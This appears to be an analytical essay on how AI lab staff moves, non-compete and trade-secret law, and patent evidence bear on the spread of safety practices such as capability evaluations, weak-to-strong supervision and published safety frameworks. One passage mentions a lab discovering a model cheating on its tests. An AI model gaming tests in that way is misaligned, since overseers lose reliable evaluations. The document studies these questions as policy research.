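OpenAI faced another such suit within a month. In July 2026 Apple sued the company, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees. According to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*, Apple alleges a coordinated scheme to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices. In early August Apple requested a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI and the two former employees from using or disclosing Apple's information (Claims Journal, *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case*, 2026).

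Apple has also said it has reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its information. It called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. With that phrase, Apple seems to be trying to avoid the weakness in xAI's case, which failed because it showed no link between the departing employees and OpenAI's own conduct. These are still allegations, and they concern devices, not AI models. But if Apple can prove that secrets were used inside OpenAI, arguing that access is not misuse won't help OpenAI much.

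### What a cautious mover leaves out

None of these cases depended on safety knowledge, but Beck Reed Riden reports that xAI's amended complaint against OpenAI listed "proprietary safety tuning protocols" as a trade secret, along with Grok's source code. Lin dismissed the case on other grounds, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a researcher may describe such methods to her next employer.

Suppose a new colleague asks her how her old lab discovered that a model was cheating on its tests. Lin's ruling reduces the new lab's risk in asking, but not her risk in answering. If she thinks an answer carries a 1% risk of a lawsuit that would cost her $2 million in legal fees and lost work, her expected cost of answering is $20,000. Most of the benefit would go to her new employer and the public. And since she can't easily tell her general skills from the old lab's secrets, she may also keep quiet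 about things she is free to share. Federal law protects certain confidential reports of trade secrets to officials, but not a conversation with a colleague.

The lawsuits don't show that this happens, because court records don't cover what people who weren't sued decided to leave unsaid. OpenAI has accused xAI of suing to intimidate employees who might leave, but OpenAI was the defendant and wanted to hire them. Its accusation was also about people being afraid to move, not about what they share afterwards. The low rate of leaks in Cowgill and colleagues' recruiter experiment doesn't answer the question either, since nobody in it had to work out whether the résumés were confidential. Better evidence would come from asking researchers who have moved between labs what they held back, and whether they were right to think they had to.

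Employers reply that they sue over theft, not ordinary job changes. Theft does seem to be a real risk. Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. If labs couldn't sue, they might also share less information with their own staff.

The rulings largely support the employers' description. The court restrained an engineer accused of copying files, and it refused to treat eight departures to the same rival as evidence of wrongdoing. But according to OpenAI's motion, xAI named five former employees in its original complaint whom it accused only of joining OpenAI. A researcher who copies nothing is in a strong legal position in California, but she could still be named in a lawsuit, and that may be enough to make her careful.

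A lab could remove some of this uncertainty itself. xAI's agreement lets a company officer authorise disclosures, so xAI could tell departing staff which evaluation methods and lessons from incidents they may share, without changing their contracts.

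## How technical knowledge travels when inventors change employers

A researcher who keeps all of her old lab's secrets still brings the skills she developed there to her new employer. Economists call this kind of knowledge spillover "learning by hiring." Nobody records what a new colleague explains in conversation, so most studies look for traces of it in patents.

### The trail in the patent records

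A patent names its inventors and usually the company that owns it, and it cites earlier patents it builds on. If an inventor is named on a company A patent in 2001 and a company B patent in 2005, she probably changed jobs in between. If company B then cites company A's patents more than similar firms do, some of A's knowledge probably came with her.

Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut studied patent citations in the American semiconductor industry in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999). They took important chip patents and tested whether later patents citing them came from the same region more often than the location of the industry alone would predict. This was true in Silicon Valley but not in most other regions. Almeida and Kogut then used the patents to reconstruct the inventors' careers, and found that knowledge stayed local where engineers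 moved between local firms. In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu found that firms learned more from a new engineer whose expertise was far from the firm's existing work.

An obvious weakness of such studies is that a firm planning to enter a field will hire people from that field, and would have cited the field's patents anyway. *Creative Destruction?*, a recent paper that links LinkedIn job histories to patents, partly avoids this problem by studying inventors who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, since they didn't choose when to leave. Their new colleagues soon produced more patents and received more citations. *Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) uses state taxes to separate the arrival of top inventors from other changes in a place, and also finds a causal effect on how much local inventors patent.

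Patents are an imperfect measure of knowledge. Companies keep many inventions secret, and patent examiners add some of the citations. Tacit knowledge rarely appears in a patent, so researchers can only infer that it moved by looking at what an inventor's new employer later invents.

### Silicon Valley and Route 128

The economist Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that in a district full of firms in one trade, the secrets of that trade are "as it were in the air". A century later, the sociologist AnnaLee Saxenian used a similar idea to explain why Silicon Valley had overtaken Route 128, the technology corridor around Boston. She argued that engineers in California often changed jobs and talked to one another, while those in Massachusetts stayed with large, closed companies.

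In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson attributed part of this difference to non-competes, which courts enforced in Massachusetts but not in California. His argument depends on a conflict between each firm's interest and the interest of all firms together. Suppose there are two firms, and each loses 3 when its engineers leave for the other but gains 5 from the engineers it hires. If neither uses non-competes, each ends up with 2. If only one uses them, it keeps its own engineers and still hires the other's, so it gets 5 while the other loses 3. Each firm therefore does better by using non-competes whatever the other does, but when both use them, each ends up with 0 instead of 2.

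California's ban kept its firms out of this trap, although the legislators who passed it in 1872 could hardly have foreseen the computer industry. Gilson warned that this explanation might not apply outside Silicon Valley, but many who cite it omit the warning. The two regions also differed in many ways besides their laws, so comparing them can't show how much the ban mattered. A better test is to compare a state that changes its law with states that don't, before and after the change.

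### What happened when states tightened the law

*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) contains the most thorough test of this kind. The figures below are from the December 2024 revision, and the abstract of the January 2026 revision has the same conclusions.

They measure enforceability with an index that Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz also used in their study of earnings. Legal researchers scored each state every year from 1991 to 2014 on seven questions, such as how much an employer must prove and whether a judge may rewrite an overbroad clause. The index is a weighted sum of these scores, rescaled to run from 0 (unenforceable) to 1 (easily enforceable). In 2002, for example, a court applying Virginia law held that continued employment was not adequate compensation for a non-compete signed after a worker had started,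 and Virginia's score on that question fell from 8 to 3 out of 10. There were 73 such changes across the country, and judges made 90% of them while deciding individual disputes. This makes it less likely that a state changed its law because its technology industry was already rising or falling.

Johnson and colleagues then ran a stacked event study, a form of difference-in-differences. For each state that changed its law, they built a separate dataset containing that state and the 11 states whose law never changed, covering the four years before the state's first change and the ten years after it. They stacked 15 of these datasets and estimated one average effect. Using separate datasets avoids comparing states that changed their laws with each other. A state that tightened its law in 1998 would be a poor comparison for one that did so in 2003, because patenting in the first state might still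 be falling.

They also weight each patent by how often later patents cite it in its first five years, so a patent with twice the average citations for its field and year counts as two.

The average law change moved the index by 0.080. A tightening of that size reduced citation-weighted patents by 15.7% in a comparison of whole states, and by 18.4% in a comparison of the same technology class across states. Patenting in the two groups of states had followed similar paths before the change, but the gap widened for ten years afterwards.

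The larger estimate comes from a coefficient of −2.56, which applies to the logarithm of patents. Take a state whose inventors would have produced 1,000 citation-weighted patents a year in some field. If its index rises from 0.60 to 0.68, the expected number is

1,000 × exp(−2.56 × 0.08) ≈ 815

The state loses an average of about 185 patents a year over the decade. If the index rose by twice as much, the expected number of patents would be about 664, so the second half of that increase would reduce patenting by slightly less than the first.

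States varied a good deal around this average. Patenting fell in 10 of the 15 states, barely changed in three and rose in two, one of which was Alaska, where people patent very little. The main estimate also leaves out California and Washington, the two states that matter most for American AI companies, because their patenting was growing too fast before their law changed for any other state to serve as a comparison. When Johnson and colleagues included them, the estimated loss was, if anything, larger, but that estimate still lacks a good comparison for these two states.

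### Fewer patents or fewer ideas

Stricter non-competes might reduce patents without reducing invention, because a firm that can stop its engineers from leaving might keep an idea secret instead of patenting it. Johnson and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. Patents also fell in drugs and medical devices, where firms patent nearly everything because rivals can copy a product by taking it apart, although this estimate is fairly uncertain. Breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, fell more than ordinary patents. Public companies were only about 1% more likely to report valuable trade secrets after the rules tightened, and the data rule out a rise of more than 2.9%.

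After an average tightening, public companies spent 10.4% more on research and development, which the study calls intangible investment, but the same group produced 31.8% fewer citation-weighted patents.

Johnson and colleagues think patenting fell because firms learned less from other firms. They tested this by comparing patents that cite at least one other American company with patents that cite none. They describe the effect on the first group as twice as large, but their coefficients, −1.65 and −0.56, put it nearer three times. An average tightening of the law reduces patents by about 12% in the first group and 4% in the second. Over the full ten years, a gap this wide would appear by chance about 29% of the time even if the law affected both groups equally. The evidence is stronger over the first five years, when that figure is about 7%. The result fits the idea that non-competes block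 learning by hiring, but it is much weaker evidence than the overall fall in patents.

Technology classes whose inventors were concentrated in states that tightened their law also lost patents nationwide, so the work doesn't seem to have simply moved to other states. An average-sized tightening in every state at once would cut patents in a typical class by an estimated 23%.

### How many moves the law prevents

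Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), working independently, reached a similar result for patents in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*. They first studied Ohio, whose supreme court suddenly made non-competes easier to enforce in 2004. They compared Ohio with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the ruling. Patenting and inventors' job moves within Ohio both fell relative to the synthetic control. They then studied 26 law changes across the country and found that an average tightening was followed by 13% fewer patents and 22% fewer job switches by inventors.

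In a later summary of their research, Reinmuth and Rockall report that after five years, patents had fallen by about 14% and the share of inventors changing employers by about 31%. Firms also began to cite their own patents more and other companies' patents less. In young technological fields, which include much of modern software, patents fell by 32%, compared with about 13% in older ones. The result for young fields is probably the closest these studies come to AI research, though they don't report any lab's patents separately.

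The two teams' estimates of the effect on job moves differ widely. Johnson and colleagues find that an average tightening of the law reduces moves by only 3.5%, and even that estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference is partly due to their correction for a distortion in patent data. An inventor's move shows up only if she patents at both firms, so when patenting falls, visible moves fall too, even if people change jobs as often as before. To measure this distortion, they simulated inventors who changed jobs at a constant rate of 8% a year, whatever the law. Visible moves in the simulation still fell after a tightening, by about two thirds as much as in the real data.

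Without the correction, their estimate would still be a fall of only about 11%, so the correction can't explain the whole difference from 31%. The teams also used different law changes and counted moves differently. Until someone reconciles the two figures, the effect on patents is better established than the explanation for it. If the true fall in moves is near 3.5%, each lost move would have to prevent a great many patents, or non-competes must also reduce invention in another way, such as by discouraging people from starting companies.

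### The case for enforcing non-competes

Johnson and colleagues cite the legal scholars Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman (2020) for the opposing view. Barnett and Sichelman think nobody has shown that non-competes harm innovation overall, so they want to keep the reasonableness test, under which courts uphold only reasonable non-competes.

Supporters of non-competes argue mainly that they encourage labs to invest in their staff. Suppose a lab could spend $1 million on training a researcher, which would make her work worth $3 million more. If a rival can hire her the day the training ends, the lab may not pay for it. Her promise to stay, even if sincere, is worth little if no court will uphold it. With an enforceable non-compete, a rival that wants her can pay the lab to release her, so she can still move and the lab gets back some of what it spent. A ban on non-competes might even prevent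 the lab from hiring her in the first place, and with it the companies she and her colleagues would later have founded.

Barnett and Sichelman worry that employers who can't stop people from leaving will tell their staff less, and cite Apple, which is known for keeping its teams apart. Firms can also teach skills that are useful only in-house, or move money away from research that a departing employee could take to a rival. Free movement could then help knowledge spread between companies but reduce how much useful knowledge employees have to take with them.

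They also think the Silicon Valley story is mostly wrong. California's ban on non-competes had more exceptions during the Valley's rise than people remember. A federal appeals court upheld some narrow non-competes in 1987 and again in the 1990s, and the state's supreme court rejected that exception only in 2008. Companies could also retain engineers with stock that vested over years, or threaten to sue over patents and trade secrets. In Massachusetts, judges often narrowed non-competes or refused to enforce them, and engineers frequently left to found companies. One study of 22 Massachusetts computer firms between 1965 and 1975 found that half of their products came directly from technology the founders had worked on for previous employers.

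Barnett and Sichelman have a simpler explanation for Boston's decline relative to Silicon Valley. Boston's leading firms had focused on minicomputers, which served technical and industrial users, while Silicon Valley made microprocessors, which went into nearly everything. When personal computers took over, Boston's firms lost their market. A federal rule change in 1979 also let pension funds invest in venture capital, and California had far more pension money to invest locally. Boston later recovered and became a leading centre of biotechnology without banning non-competes.

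They make an equally serious criticism of earlier statistical studies, several of which misclassified states such as Connecticut and Washington when sorting them by whether they enforce non-competes. The study of Michigan inventors by Marx, Strumsky and Fleming assumes that non-competes signed before Michigan repealed its ban in 1985 became enforceable after the repeal. But the repeal contained a savings clause, and courts went on refusing to enforce those contracts. Only new contracts could bind anyone, so the repeal's effect should have grown slowly as employers got people to sign them, but the study found that it was strong at first and then faded. This is a good reason to put much less weight on the Michigan result.

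### What the newer studies answer

The newer studies meet many of these objections. They cover many states and use a graded index instead of a crude two-group division. Most of the law changes they study are court rulings, which normally apply to contracts people have already signed, so Michigan's savings clause has no close counterpart. Johnson and colleagues got nearly the same result after allowing for changes in trade secret law, including inevitable disclosure. Their tests make it unlikely that firms replaced patents with secrets, and Reinmuth and Rockall found no shift away from patents on processes, which are easier to hide than products.

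Barnett and Sichelman are partly right about investment. Firms do spend more on research when they can keep their staff, but the extra spending doesn't make up for the other effects of non-compete clauses. Consistent with this, *Worker Heterogeneity and the Effect of Non-Competes on Firm Performance* (He and Wintoki, 2026) finds that when states weakened enforcement, companies that rely heavily on knowledge workers became more profitable and productive relative to others.

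Other objections still stand. The index measures what courts would allow, and none of these studies has data on which inventors had signed a non-compete or which employers tried to enforce one. Research spending is also not the same as training, and patent data can't show whether a company has stopped telling its engineers what other teams are doing. That last gap may matter most for AI labs, because a lab can divide its staff into closed teams much more easily than it can stop spending on research.

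The studies don't support Gilson's account of Silicon Valley either, since the main estimate by Johnson and colleagues excludes California. They also measure modest changes in enforceability, so predicting the effect of a complete ban means extrapolating well beyond the data. In *Time's up for non-compete agreements*, Reinmuth and Rockall say that weaker enforcement than the current level would probably help innovation, but they explicitly don't claim that a ban would maximise it.

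### When AI workers change jobs

Unlike the research above, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) look specifically at AI workers in *AI Spillover is Different*. They measure company sales, which avoids the problems with patents. They searched about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI-related words in job titles and descriptions, and found about 1.2 million AI workers. They traced these workers' moves into US public companies from nearly 16,000 other employers.

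Wang and colleagues calculated an "AI pool" for each company, which measures how AI-intensive the firms it hired its AI workers from were. Suppose a company hired ten AI workers over five years, eight from a firm where 5% of employees work on AI and two from a firm where 1% do. Its AI pool is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%. They then tested whether companies with a larger pool sold more than others in the same industry, controlling for materials, capital, AI staff and other staff.

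Doubling the AI pool is associated with only about 0.35% higher sales, based on an estimated coefficient of about 0.005. Earlier studies of ordinary IT workers found coefficients of 0.02 to 0.03. Wang and colleagues nonetheless describe the AI effect as two to three times larger, because AI workers made up only about 0.2% of the workforce, compared with about 2% for IT workers. Dividing each effect by that group's share of the workforce gives a ratio of about 1.7 to 2.5. This is a reasonable way to compare the value of individual workers, but the total gain from AI workers' moves was still much smaller than the gain from IT workers' moves.

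The paper's other main finding is that the gains depend on which firms the workers come from. Companies benefited when they hired from "flat" firms, which have few layers of management, or "lean" ones, which experiment quickly and often. Once Wang and colleagues accounted for these traits, the AI pool itself no longer had a statistically significant effect. Workers from these firms also tended to have broader jobs and to get larger raises when they moved, which fits the idea that they brought more useful knowledge.

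The measure of flatness is hard to accept, though, because the firms it rates as flat are mostly just the large ones. It divides a firm's number of employees by its number of management levels, which cannot exceed twelve. A company with 50,000 employees and ten levels scores 5,000, while a start-up with 40 employees and four levels scores 10. The result may therefore mean that companies gain from hiring AI workers who trained at large firms, as earlier research found for IT.

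It is also unclear how much of the difference in sales was caused by hiring, since successful companies may find it easier to recruit from AI-intensive firms. Wang and colleagues try to isolate the effect of hiring by using the strictness of non-compete law in the states the workers came from, which affects who can move but is outside the hiring company's control. These results also suggest that hiring raises sales. But the method works only if the law affects the company's sales solely through hiring, and the nationwide losses that Johnson and colleagues found suggest that strict enforcement can hurt firms in other states in ways unrelated to hiring.

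The study also offers little evidence about moves between leading labs. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period, so the study could include them as employers that workers left but could not measure what they gained from hiring. Most of the 1.2 million workers probably applied AI to ordinary business problems and never trained a frontier model. Sales are also a slow and partial measure of what a lab learns. If a new hire saved her lab from repeating a failed training run, the data would show the benefit only if the lab later sold more because of it.

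## Whether safety practices spread between labs in the same way

The patent studies track knowledge that firms would mostly rather keep from competitors. Safety knowledge is partly different, because labs publish a lot of it and some want rivals to copy it. Limits on job moves can slow the spread only of knowledge that people can't learn from written work, and how much that is depends on the kind of knowledge.

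### What a rival can read and what it has to hire

A published safety method can spread between labs without anyone changing jobs. One example is the dangerous capability evaluation, a set of tasks that shows how close a model is to being able to help someone cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes several versions, including trials that measure how much an AI system helps a person with a difficult or dangerous task. Any competitor can read the description and start building its own. DeepMind has borrowed from Anthropic in the same way. Because a lab can't run its tests constantly, it needs a safety buffer, an alarm level low enough that a model which reaches it is still some way from being dangerous. The paper cites a 2024 Anthropic document for one way of measuring the buffer, in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted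 for better algorithms).

Written company policies spread just as easily once a lab publishes them, but unpublished results and incidents don't. If a model fails a test before release and the lab fixes it quietly, competitors may repeat the mistake, and a departing researcher's NDA probably forbids her to warn them. Some of this secrecy is sensible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system could be sensitive to share.

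Running an evaluation and judging whether a model is ready for release also take tacit skill. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that evaluation is widely considered an immature science, or even an "art". Anthropic (2026) gives an example in a post about the third version of its safety policy. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because stronger models are out before such trials finish. Staff therefore have to use judgment to decide what to do with the model, and the most direct way for another lab to get that skill is to hire a researcher who has made such decisions.

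An employee who changes labs can bring only part of what made her old lab careful. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on studies of disasters such as the Challenger explosion to argue that safety depends on a whole organisation and not on separate techniques. It describes how large technology companies keep their services running with an "error budget", a limit on acceptable failures that can delay new launches once a team exceeds it. The budget works because the company's leaders committed to it in advance. A new hire could explain an error budget to her colleagues, but she can't bring her old leaders' commitment with her. The paper argues from case studies and doesn't measure how much less effective a practice becomes when it moves between labs, but it suggests that a lab can learn a practice from a new hire and still fail to make it work.

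### From OpenAI to Anthropic

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that its vice president of research, Dario Amodei, was leaving and that he and "a handful of" colleagues were planning a new project, which became Anthropic. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* found that only one of Anthropic's publicly listed employees had not come from OpenAI. Most of the others had left OpenAI between December 2020 and January 2021.

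When Anthropic raised its first large funding round in May 2021, it listed its team's earlier work (Anthropic, 2021). The list included circuit-based interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, and learning from human preferences, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. The new company continued this work. By its second round, it reported progress in reverse engineering small language models and said it had developed basic techniques for making models more "helpful and harmless".

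The founders carried a research programme with them, but much of it was already public. The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences had authors at both OpenAI and DeepMind, so two rivals shared that method before any of these people moved. The founders can be credited with their skill and their decision to spend a new company's money on this work. Nobody has measured what OpenAI lost. When it announced the departure of its head of research, OpenAI said that its focus on safety research had never been stronger, but this is weak evidence because a company would be expected to say so in that situation.

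The case of Jan Leike is easier to follow because he had published the work he went on to continue. He co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In December 2023 the team's members published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner among the authors. It studies whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising machines that are smarter than they are. The researchers train the strong model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included, and calculate the "performance gap recovered":

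PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score when trained on correct answers − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model would score 90% after training on correct answers. If the strong model scores 75% after learning from the weak model, it has recovered half the gap, and the PGR is 0.5.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. He said his new team would work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research". *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) described the job as sounding almost identical to his old one.

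In April 2026 Leike and Kirchner, by then both at Anthropic, returned to the problem with Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000, though one of their best ideas made no clear difference when the team tried it on a production model. An August 2026 study from Anthropic cites a 2023 text by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, his co-lead at OpenAI, when introducing the idea that labs might let AI automate alignment research.

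The weak-to-strong method could spread without Leike changing labs. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) built on the OpenAI paper in the month he changed jobs, and it cites another group's mathematical analysis of the same problem. With Leike and Kirchner, Anthropic gained people who already knew the problem well and wanted to spend years on it. OpenAI had meanwhile disbanded the superalignment team, so this line of work seems to have moved from one lab to the other more than it spread between them. A simple count of job moves would miss that distinction.

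California law mattered in both cases because OpenAI couldn't have enforced a non-compete against any of these people. With a year of paid garden leave, Leike would have started at Anthropic in mid-2025. Other researchers could have kept using his paper in the meantime, but his team would have had to start without him.

Wen and colleagues also write that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. If they are right, AI agents will take over much of the work that labs now hire people for, and labs will compete even harder for people with good judgement about evaluations.

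### The frameworks anyone could copy

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe dangers and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. The frameworks then spread quickly:

| Date | Event |
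|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | OpenAI announces a Preparedness team and plans a policy of its own |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
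| December 2025 | Twelve companies have done so |

Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months". The dates fit OpenAI well but DeepMind less well, since its framework came eight months later. Both companies also had another reason to act, because the British government was advocating such policies in 2023, as Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* acknowledges. Anthropic had also borrowed the idea, writing in its 2023 announcement that METR, then called ARC Evals, had led the development of a framework "which inspired our approach".

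Neither OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* nor the text that OpenAI (2023) published two months later gives any sign that a new hire brought the idea for its framework. No hire was needed, because Anthropic's policy was online. Job changes may have mattered one step earlier, since METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. There is otherwise no good reason to attribute the spread of frameworks to people changing jobs.

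Safety frameworks spread between labs faster than the specific commitments in them. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks, but conditions for halting a model's development in only eight. Seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. A test that fails to do this can make a dangerous model look safe.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. On how often to test models, for example, Anthropic scored 100% and the South Korean company Naver 90%, while seven of the twelve scored 10% or less. Those seven could copy that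 commitment by adding a few sentences to their policies, so a lack of knowledge can't be what stops them.

The gap was widest in governance, such as risk committees and audits, where the best existing commitments would score 75% and the median was 20%. In risk analysis even the best would score only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. If so, hiring won't help much with either problem, because companies already know how to set up an audit and a new employee can't bring a method that no lab has. All of these scores measure what companies wrote down, and what they do internally could be better or worse.

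Companies can also copy a weaker policy. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally in February 2026, when it released the third version of its safety framework. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI argues that it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to make a promise it won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

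### Sharing between labs without changing jobs

Labs can also share unpublished knowledge directly, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to Stelling and colleagues, Amazon's framework describes sharing threat patterns and responses through the Forum, and Anthropic commits to sharing information about potentially dangerous capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with organisations like the Forum. But seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less on sharing information with peers and governments, and OpenAI scored 10% because it didn't specify what it would share. Labs are probably least willing to share incidents that would embarrass them or reveal how they train their models.

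In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. This let each company see what a rival's tests could find without anyone changing jobs. They tested only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have feared that testing unreleased ones would draw regulators' attention. They may equally have wanted to keep those models away from a competitor.

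Outside evaluators may be the closest substitute for a job move. An organisation that tests models for several labs learns which methods work and can apply that experience at the next lab. Anthropic said METR's expertise was instrumental in the design of Anthropic's own evaluation procedures. But evaluators see only what the labs let them see. None of the twelve frameworks contains a promise not to interfere with an outside evaluator's findings, and none scores above 25% for letting outsiders vet or contribute to evaluation methods. Evaluators also usually leave before the lab debates whether to release the model, so they may not learn much about how it makes that decision.

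American antitrust law adds another obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm to competition. Felstead thinks most safety collaborations would probably survive this test, but that the uncertainty alone can deter companies. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The hardest case is an agreement to pause development together when a model proves dangerous, because a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output.

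Felstead proposes new antitrust guidelines that protect safety research, or an exemption like the one Congress created in 2015 for sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan in advance. Anthropic has said that clearer rules would help, but there is little evidence on how many collaborations labs have abandoned because of antitrust law. Labs may also cite antitrust risk to avoid sharing work they want to keep private for other reasons.

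Antitrust law discourages labs from sharing some safety knowledge directly. A researcher who changes employers doesn't raise that problem, because her move isn't an agreement between competitors, but her NDA and the fear of a trade-secret suit discourage her from passing on what she knows.

### A simple model of arrival

The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose m people move from a lab with a certain safety practice to a lab without it, and each has a probability q of bringing the practice with them. If their chances are independent, the probability that the practice arrives is

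1 − (1 − q)^m

With ten moves and q = 0.1, the chance is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If stricter non-competes reduced moves by 22%, as Reinmuth and Rockall found for inventors after an average change in the law, there would be 7.8 moves on average instead of ten.

| Chance that the practice has arrived | q = 0.1 | q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten moves | 65% | 18% |
| 22% fewer moves | 56% | 15% |
| Ten people leave over two years, each with a year of garden leave (chance at the end of the second year) | 41% | 10% |

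A fall in moves matters most when few movers have the relevant knowledge. If half of all movers could bring the practice, the chance would stay above 99% with or without the restriction. If only 2% could (q = 0.02), the restriction would lower the chance by about a fifth. Skill in judging a release is probably closer to this second case, because few people at any lab take part in such decisions. If moves fall by only 3.5%, as Johnson and colleagues estimate, the chance in the second case drops only from 65% to 64%.

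Garden leave delays moves but doesn't prevent them. The last row of the table assumes that five people leave each year, so only the first five have started their new jobs by the end of the second year. The chance reaches 65% a year later, when the other five have started. But some knowledge goes out of date while people wait. If a year away halves each person's chance of bringing something still useful, q drops from 0.1 to 0.05, and the chance never gets above about 40%.

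The restriction matters much less when a method is published. If a method has a 90% chance of reaching the second lab through a paper, ten employee moves raise this to 96.5%, and the 7.8 moves expected under the restriction raise it to 95.6%, a difference of less than one percentage point. This is roughly the situation of the safety frameworks and the weak-to-strong method.

The model doesn't account for overlap in what movers know. People often leave in groups and know the same things, as Anthropic's founders did, so ten movers may bring little more than three would. The model also leaves out the possibility that the new lab ignores them, and the fact that safety researchers don't spread out at random. Kroll and colleagues point out that leading experts can choose their employer and move partly based on how serious a firm seems about safety. Leike went to a lab that already had a reputation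 for safety. For a lab with a poor reputation, m could be close to zero even if people are free to move there.

### The same people know how to build stronger models

The most serious objection is that people who change labs bring knowledge of how to build more capable models as well as safety practices. Anthropic's 2021 account of its team's earlier work also lists GPT-3, at the time OpenAI's most powerful language model, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Tom Brown, GPT-3's lead engineer, was among those who left OpenAI. Their departure led to another lab working on interpretability, but that lab also became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, and more competition could leave every lab with less time for safety. Felstead quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI and warned that even if one lab behaves responsibly, "others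 can still cut corners to catch up".

Safety knowledge and capabilities knowledge overlap, so it is hard to stop one from spreading without stopping the other. Learning from human preferences was a safety method that also made chatbots useful enough to sell. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", a safety paper, has the subtitle "Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision". Anthropic argues that working with frontier models is essential for developing new safety methods, so a safety lab needs people who can build such models. This may well be true, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in believing it because it sells frontier models.

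One reply is that capabilities spread quickly anyway. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If leads shrink that fast, limits on job moves may protect very little while still slowing the spread of the safety skills that depend most on people. The arrival model supports this up to a point. A technique that many people know will reach other labs even if fewer of those people move, and the basic techniques for building a strong AI system are probably more widely known than the skill of judging a dangerous one.

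But the reply is weaker against garden leave. Suppose half of all movers could bring a certain training technique. With five moves in the first year, the technique has a 97% chance of arriving by the end of that year, but no chance if every mover must first take a year of garden leave. A year's delay could matter a great deal in a race between labs, so someone who mainly wants to slow the race might accept losing some safety knowledge to get it.

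Abiri's figure also doesn't measure how much hiring helped close the gap, since companies can catch up by reading papers or studying a rival's released models. Wang and colleagues found gains from hiring AI workers, but they didn't study collaborations or shared technology platforms, so their results can't show how much hiring matters compared with other routes. The evidence doesn't yet establish whether freer movement of employees makes AI safer on balance.

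### How to measure the net effect

Some of the data needed to test whether safety practices spread through hiring already exists. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) maps moves of AI workers between firms, and METR's *Published company policies* lists dated versions of the labs' safety frameworks, including nine of Anthropic's since September 2023. Researchers could score each version as Stelling and colleagues did, then test whether a company improves on a criterion after it hires someone from the company that scores highest on it. They would need to compare these companies with others that could read the same frameworks but hired nobody from the top-scoring company.

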